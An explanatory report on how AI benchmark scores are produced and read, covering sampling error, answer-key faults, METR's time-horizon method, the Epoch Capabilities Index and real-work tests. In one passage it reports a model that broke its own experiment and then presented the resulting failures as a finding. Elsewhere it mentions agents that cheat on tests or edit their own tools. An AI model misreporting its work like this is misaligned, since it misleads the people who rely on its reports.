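Somebody else can rerun a test to find out whether the setup distorted the score. When Epoch AI reran GPQA for leading models from 2023 to 2025, most developers' published scores came close to its own. Agent tests are harder to repeat because outsiders often don't know which harness was used. Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, notes that the choice of harness can change a model's score several-fold, and proposes a standard record of which model ran in which harness, broken down into eight components. The record would also have to cover changes during a test, because some agents edit their own tools as they work.

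### Chance

Even if models A and B took a clean test in the same harness, A may have won by luck. The 200 questions are a sample from all the questions that the hospital might have asked, and another 200 would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one such sample to the next. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, it is

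SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points, for model A and 2.7 points for model B. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so A's score on the whole pool of questions is plausibly between 80% and 90%. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2.5² + 2.7²) = 3.7 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap then runs from about −4 to +10, so B could be the better model.

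This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. In fact they answered the same questions, and a sample that happens to be hard is usually hard for both. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by looking at the questions on which the models differ. Suppose that both were right on 160 questions and both wrong on 26, that A alone was right on *b* = 10 and that B alone was right on *c* = 4. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which is again 3 points, but its standard error is now

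√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(14 − 0.18)/200 = 0.0186,

or 1.9 points. The interval shrinks to about −0.6 to +6.6.

The paired interval is half as wide as the unpaired one and favours A, but it still includes zero. If the models were equally good, each of the 14 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, would turn up about 18% of the time. On a longer test with the same pattern of answers, the paired interval would exclude zero after about 300 questions, whereas the unpaired one would need about 1,200. An outsider can make the paired comparison only if the tester publishes the result for every question, not just the totals.

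The formula for the standard error also assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the hospital's test consists of 40 case histories with five questions about each. A model that misreads a case may get all five wrong, so the questions come in clusters. With *m* questions in each cluster and a correlation ρ between the results within a cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of

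√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is √3, so A's standard error rises from 2.5 points to 4.4, and the 200 questions provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. Clustering can also weaken the paired result. If A's 10 solo successes all came from two case histories, they are closer to two pieces of evidence than to ten.

The formula becomes unreliable near the top of the scale. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. A better rule for a perfect score on *n* questions is that the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A model that answers all 200 questions correctly may therefore still get 1.5% of such questions wrong, which would matter in a hospital that sees thousands of patients.

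A model's answers to the same question can also vary by chance. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leading model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. Testers can reduce this variation by repeating a test and averaging the results, but they need more questions to reduce the variation that comes from which questions happen to be on the test.

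### Faulty questions and answer keys

Statistical methods assume that the marking is right. Model A's lead is six questions, so six wrong entries in the answer key could account for all of it. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* divides benchmark faults into ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key and grading errors. In one grading error described by Stanford University (2025), the key gave "$5" and the software marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. Such errors are easy to make, because about 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on exact matches between the answer and the key.

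Faulty marking can also be too generous. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a blog post by jonathanpgabor, examines a coding benchmark whose problems came from the programming contest site Codeforces. Codeforces users submit inputs that expose hidden errors in programs, and the site adds these inputs to its tests. The benchmark did not use those tests, and some incorrect programs passed its own public tests.

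Checking every question in a benchmark by hand takes a lot of work. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, has about 14,000 questions. Truong and colleagues therefore look for odd patterns in the answers of many models. For example, if strong models tend to miss a question that weak ones get right, the question may be flawed. An AI model screens the suspicious questions first, and human experts examine what remains. Stanford AI Lab reports that on nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method flagged were flawed. That figure does not measure how many flawed questions the method missed, and the method could easily miss one that misleads all models equally.

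Comparing two models requires less checking. The hospital can ask a doctor to read only the 14 questions on which A and B disagree, because the others don't affect the gap between their scores. Wrong answers in the key can also expose contamination. If 10 of the 200 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 99% must be reproducing some of the errors, most likely because it has seen the key.

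Most people who read a score will never look at the questions, so they need someone else to do it. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Reviewers grade a benchmark as verified or flawed, or record that they lack the information to decide. Mantell and Stewart report that in a batch later that month, reviewers verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but a buyer who relies on one of the four without a verdict has no way to find out whether it is sound.

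### Hardt's case for repairing benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, considers them broken "but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he points out that researchers did not follow statisticians' advice to lock test questions away. They put the questions on the internet and competed for years over the same ones. This should have made the results worthless, yet the field made enormous progress that way.

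Hardt's explanation is that rankings can stay the same under conditions that change the scores. In the 2010s, researchers measured progress in image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The programs that did best on it also tended to do best on other collections, though their scores changed. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of messy web data that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main programs of the period on it from scratch, the programs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

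Language models have upset this arrangement, because nobody outside the companies that make them knows what they were trained on. A worse model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test", as Hardt puts it, even if it never saw the actual questions. Hardt proposes giving every model extra training on the same material for the task before testing it. This adjusts for unequal practice without requiring a search of the training data.

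Another problem is that when a leaderboard combines many tests into one ranking, adding other models can reverse the order of two models already on it. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place over three tests. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads. Then two weaker models join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt points out that voting theorists have long known that no method of combining rankings is perfect, and that more varied tests make the result more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

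Hardt is least hopeful about tests of models that know more than the people who mark them. AI models can do the marking, but they are biased in their own favour. Statisticians can correct for this with a small number of answers that humans have checked. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers, so 500 would be as useful as 1,000 at most. Making benchmarks harder as models improve is not a sure solution either. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that Hardt's group has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

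These repairs mostly help with ranking models. Giving two models equal preparation would show which one learns better. That is useful to researchers, but the hospital is buying a model as it comes. Outsiders also can't always give a commercial model extra training. And as Hardt acknowledges, actual scores don't carry over even between similar sets of questions, so the hospital still has to test the model on questions like those it will face.

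### A checklist for reading a score

- Could the model have trained on the questions? Look for its score on new or secret ones, and for human results that show whether those are equally hard.
- Did anyone read the records of successful attempts to look for cheating, and how did they count the cases they found?
- Which harness, effort setting and budget produced the score? If two models ran in different harnesses, don't compare them.
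- How wide is the 95% interval, and does it allow for clustered questions? For two models on the same test, ask for the paired interval.
- Has anyone independent checked the questions and the answer key? If not, start with the questions on which the models disagree.

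## Measuring progress over time

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires comparing models released years apart, but few benchmarks stay useful for that long. Older models get almost nothing right on a hard benchmark, and newer models get almost everything right on an easy one. METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale to address this problem. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

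The time horizon is the better known of the two. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Whether the graph supports such claims depends on how METR makes it.

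### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The first step is to time people doing the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

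Next, METR picks a harness by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, then has the model attempt each test task several times. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and people review any that look like cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

METR chooses the values of *h* and *b* that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from eight to sixteen.

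Suppose that *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 0.6. The model then has an 86% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a 16-hour task. To find its 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8. The formula becomes

0.6 × (log₂ 8 − log₂ *t*) = ln 4 = 1.386,

so log₂ 8 − log₂ *t* is 2.31, and *t* is 2^2.31, or about five, times shorter than 8 hours. That makes the 80% horizon about 1.6 hours. The same calculation for 99% gives less than two and a half minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore tells a buyer little unless the buyer also knows the percentage that goes with it. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80%. It does not publish one for 99%, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

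The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one, so retrying a failed task helps less than the figure suggests. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, whereas METR's curves would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

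The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knew the code might need much less time. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Debugging a complicated system is a long task in METR's sense when each repair reveals a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

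### Doubling times

When METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the points lie close to a straight line. A straight line here means exponential growth, with the horizon doubling at regular intervals. If it doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*D*) in a year.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and re-estimated the trend in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which uses 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

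| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The 2019 figure for Time Horizon 1.1 reuses the original estimates for three early models that METR did not test again.)

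Over two years, the first rate would raise the horizon of new models from five hours to about 66 hours, the second to 240 hours and the third to nearly 1,500 hours. In working time, those horizons range from less than two weeks to more than eight months. Rounding also changes the estimated growth rate. METR describes 196 days as seven months, and the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* converts seven months into growth of 3.3 times a year, whereas the unrounded figure gives 3.6.

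The faster recent rates could reflect a real acceleration, but they are based on few models. Time Horizon 1.1 covers 14 models, 11 of which set a record when they came out. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or growth by a factor of 4.8 to 10.6 a year.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. Between the two versions, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, although the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two GPT-4 models dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. The trend line became steeper because the early points fell and the late ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid criteria for choosing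 them. It also switched to different testing software at the same time, but found that this made little difference. Most of the change in the growth rate therefore came from the tasks, so a forecast based on either rate depends on METR's selection.

METR fits an exponential curve because, for models up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, as METR points out. Tiny differences in the early data also lead to very different ceilings, so the data can't show whether or when growth will level off.

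### Running out of long tasks

METR can't locate the point at which a model fails half the time without tasks that the model fails, and it began to run out of such tasks in early 2026. On Time Horizon 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 12 hours. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

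The upper end of that interval is more than twice the length of METR's longest task, which takes about 30 hours. METR calculates its intervals by drawing random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve to each sample. When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, some samples contain hardly any failures, and the fitted curve then reaches 50% far beyond the longest tested task. The lower end is more informative because it falls within the range of tasks the model attempted.

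Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March this already seemed much too low. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged a shortage of longer tasks, noting that those behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A measurement above 16 hours was still evidence of a very capable model, but the exact figure meant little.

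Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing one that takes a working week would require about 160 hours of expert labour, and some attempts would fail. Cotra doubted that METR could make similar software tasks fast enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year.

METR published new estimates on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities that could help speed up AI research, and the paper's full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI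 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information showing that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. A 40-hour working week is about twice what Cotra calculated for the end of 2026 by extending the trend from 2019 to 2025. METR's figure in March 2025 was a doubling about every seven months for the whole period. Both news reports describe the original graph as showing a doubling every four months, which is closer to the rate since 2023 and makes the new rate look like no change.

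Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

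Two kinds of task are too few to establish how far judgment lags behind, and a single round of tests can't show whether the gap is closing. But the result agrees with METR's earlier findings that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The working-week horizon therefore applies to self-contained tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company records of real work show far shorter horizons.

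### What the statistical criticisms change

Some of the most detailed criticism of the time horizon comes from METR. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because METR's curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task. When the model does fail a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

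Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR had also found a mistake in its method, a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Most of these changes stay within the published intervals, but partly because the intervals are wide. Rankings depend less on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and then tried a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in much the same way and gave horizons of a similar order of magnitude.

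Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned a deeper assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve (a spline) fitted to the data and shared by all 26 models. The spline was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Elsewhere it was close to METR's straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's graph.

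Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted results on hidden groups of tasks better than their baseline, a slightly improved form of METR's method, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 period. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their plot of these abilities was almost identical to METR's graph. METR's graph may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length.

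Their data stop at tasks of about 30 hours. They warn that longer tasks may not follow the straight line, and that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again. The working-week horizons from November are in this longer range. If the new tasks were no harder for AI than one-day tasks, a jump from one day to one week would be a much smaller achievement than it looks.

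Another criticism is that the human times are imprecise. Barry estimated that 80% of single attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With data this noisy, METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A simpler check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered them by only 10–15%.

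ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction. METR generally uses only the times of people who succeeded, but a task that some experts fail is probably harder than those times suggest. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the timings were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

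The doubling time holds up if METR's task times are all wrong by the same factor. If every task takes *c* times as long as METR thinks, then every horizon *h* becomes *ch*. Since log₂(*ch*) = log₂ *c* + log₂ *h*, the whole line moves up or down and its slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the proportional error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one way this could happen, though the public data can't test it. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If METR times four-minute tasks correctly but lists a task at four hours that would take a typical expert eight, then a measured rise from four minutes to four hours is 5.9 doublings, while the true rise is 6.9. The true doubling time would then be about 14% shorter. If METR overestimates the longest tasks, as Barry suspects it does for some, the true doubling time would be longer.

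Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of the statistical choices. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out hardly changes most models' 50% horizons, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Contamination could explain those results, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model is generally good at tasks of this kind.

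These errors matter a great deal when comparing new models, but much less when measuring the long-run trend. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, or between four and five months of progress at recent rates. METR's estimate for the first version of GPT-4, from 2023, was 3.5 minutes, and a working week is almost 700 times as long. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but no error the critics have found is nearly large enough to explain a rise of that size on tasks of this kind.

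### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon works only for tasks that someone can time, and only where human time predicts difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a low correlation between human time and difficulty on video-understanding tasks, and that other researchers found a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes a scale that needs no human times and combines many benchmarks so that people can compare models over time.

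The index draws on item-response theory, a set of methods that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The methods give each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. In a standard version, the expected score is

1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

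Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer one scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and the newest scores 88% on the hard one. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0 and both slopes at 1, the oldest model has an ability of 0, the middle one an ability of 2, the hard benchmark a difficulty of 2 and the newest model an ability of 4. The oldest and newest models have no test in common, but they can be placed on the same scale because the middle model took both tests. The formula predicts that the newest would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the oldest 12% on the hard one. A scale like this can outlast any single benchmark, as long as some models take both the old tests and the new ones.

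The link works only if both benchmarks measure roughly the same ability. The index also has no natural unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. A high value shows that a model does well on the benchmarks relative to others, without showing what it can do. In November 2026 the two models at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

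Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has a suitable scale for claims about the size or speed of progress. Such claims need an interval scale, on which each unit always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmark scores usually rank models in roughly the right order, but the same small gain in score may correspond to a huge gain in real ability at one point on the scale and a trivial one at another. Lewis notes that any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, while later improvements in that rate would matter much less.

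If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the newest of the three models above is as far ahead of the middle one as the middle one is ahead of the oldest. If the hard benchmark has a slope of 0.5 instead, the same 88% gives the newest model an ability of 6, and the second step is twice as large as the first, although the scores and the order of the models have not changed. With results from many models, a statistician can estimate the slopes instead of assuming them, but the estimates still depend on the shape of the curve. The scores alone do not determine which shape gives equal steps in real ability.

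The time horizon avoids part of this objection because hours are a real unit. One task can take people twice as long as another, and a firm that wants to hand over week-long tasks can measure how often a model completes them without judging how intelligent it is. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. A doubled horizon therefore describes task length, and it takes further evidence to show that the model has become twice as capable in any other sense.

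The objection is strongest against claims that progress has sped up. METR estimated that the models' scores on AECI, an Anthropic measure, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If a point near the top of that scale stood for about half as much real improvement as a point lower down, ability would not have improved any faster than before. METR was uncertain what caused the change.

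One way to test a claim that AI progress has sped up is to check whether several differently constructed measures show it, since they are less likely to all be distorted in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted these fields, and computers can check the answers. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, did not speed up in the same way, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it and could easily have missed a change. The agreement between the three measures is decent evidence that something sped up in those two fields, but it provides little evidence about how much, or about work whose quality a computer can't check.

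## Testing models on real work

Much paid work has no answer key, and automatically graded benchmarks leave most of it out. Two other test designs come closer to real use. To test whether a model could take over a piece of work, researchers give it a job that people are paid to do and judge the result as an employer or client would. To measure how much a model helps a person who is still doing the work, they randomly assign people to work with AI or without it, or with different models, and compare what they achieve.

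### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

In October 2026 Epoch AI published the results of testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

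Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. If a person had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for changes.

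The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier criteria. For example, they suggested promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A report with a mistake like that could meet most of its criteria and still mislead its readers.

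Flawed work can still save time if it is quick to repair. Suppose a report takes a researcher ten hours to write. If checking a model's draft takes two hours and fixing it takes four, the researcher saves four hours. But if the experiment turns out to be badly designed, the researcher may have to start again and spend twelve hours in total. Both drafts could score 65%, so the score is better evidence of whether a model can replace the researcher than of whether it can help one.

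The models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch AI's style, it crammed in too much information, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple chart. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

Epoch AI dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but the average score then doesn't measure how much of Epoch AI's work a model could take over. A model could take over more of that work while its score on the remaining tasks stayed at 65%.

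Hong reran the test in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none passed. A pass mark this high can hide a lot of improvement, since a draft fails whether it needs an hour of repairs or a day. The test is also small, with eleven tasks across five areas, and it covers only one employer. A firm with lower standards for graphics might have accepted some of the work. A new employee, unlike the models, would also have received comments on a first draft and a chance to revise it.

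Epoch AI has also tested models on a much longer job, an entire research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find a new machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye describe these as early results and compare the models with only one human discovery, which may have been unusually hard to match.

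### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers many more tasks and employers. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI from real freelance assignments. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, totalling over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

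An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, nearly double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the best score in July 2026 as 16.1%. The 0.3-point difference between that and Fable 5's score is less than one project.

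A rate of 15.8% is 38 projects out of 240. The standard error gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 20%, so the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be chance. But the newer models also ran in better harnesses, with a full desktop computer, more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other models $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have hit the limit too often. The increase therefore shows how much more freelance work well-equipped agents can complete, but not how much of the gain came from the models.

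The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then had it mark two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.25% and 8.33% for the human evaluators. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Judging a project properly requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which current agents do badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, which was crude and misshapen, but an evaluator could only discover this by opening the 3D model.

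Human judges are slower and more expensive, and they can be too strict. The index compares each AI delivery with the work of a professional who completed the commission, so that professional's work passes by definition. A second professional might not match it every time. In METR's code review, for example, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written repairs their projects had already adopted. Most freelancers therefore probably couldn't achieve an automation rate of 100% under the same rules.

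The index also shows that the models' success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer, so a time horizon would describe these results poorly. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on the index to rise as AI becomes more useful in practice. But they warn that even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. A freelance brief specifies what the client wants and includes the necessary files, whereas in many jobs finding out what the client wants is a large part of the work.

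### Comparing people with and without AI

An uplift study measures how much AI changes what people achieve. In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses AI, or on which tasks. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except AI use, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from the AI. Comparing programmers who already use AI with programmers who don't is less reliable, because the users may have been faster to begin with or have easier work. Having one programmer do the same task with and without AI doesn't help much either, since the second attempt benefits from the first.

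If the result is the time that a task takes, the effect is

*S* = (average time with AI)/(average time without AI) − 1.

A value of −50% means tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% means they take twice as long. People often report speed instead, which makes the same result sound different. If tasks take 20% less time, the person works 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast.

In an early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers all had to write the same simple web server as quickly as they could. Those who had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, took about 56% less time than those who didn't. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that most programming is nothing like this task. A basic web server also probably resembles many programs in the model's training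 data.

METR ran a trial using developers' real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 bugs and improvements in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had described the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting a job into smaller pieces, as developers can in studies that count lines of code or completed tasks. When the METR developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

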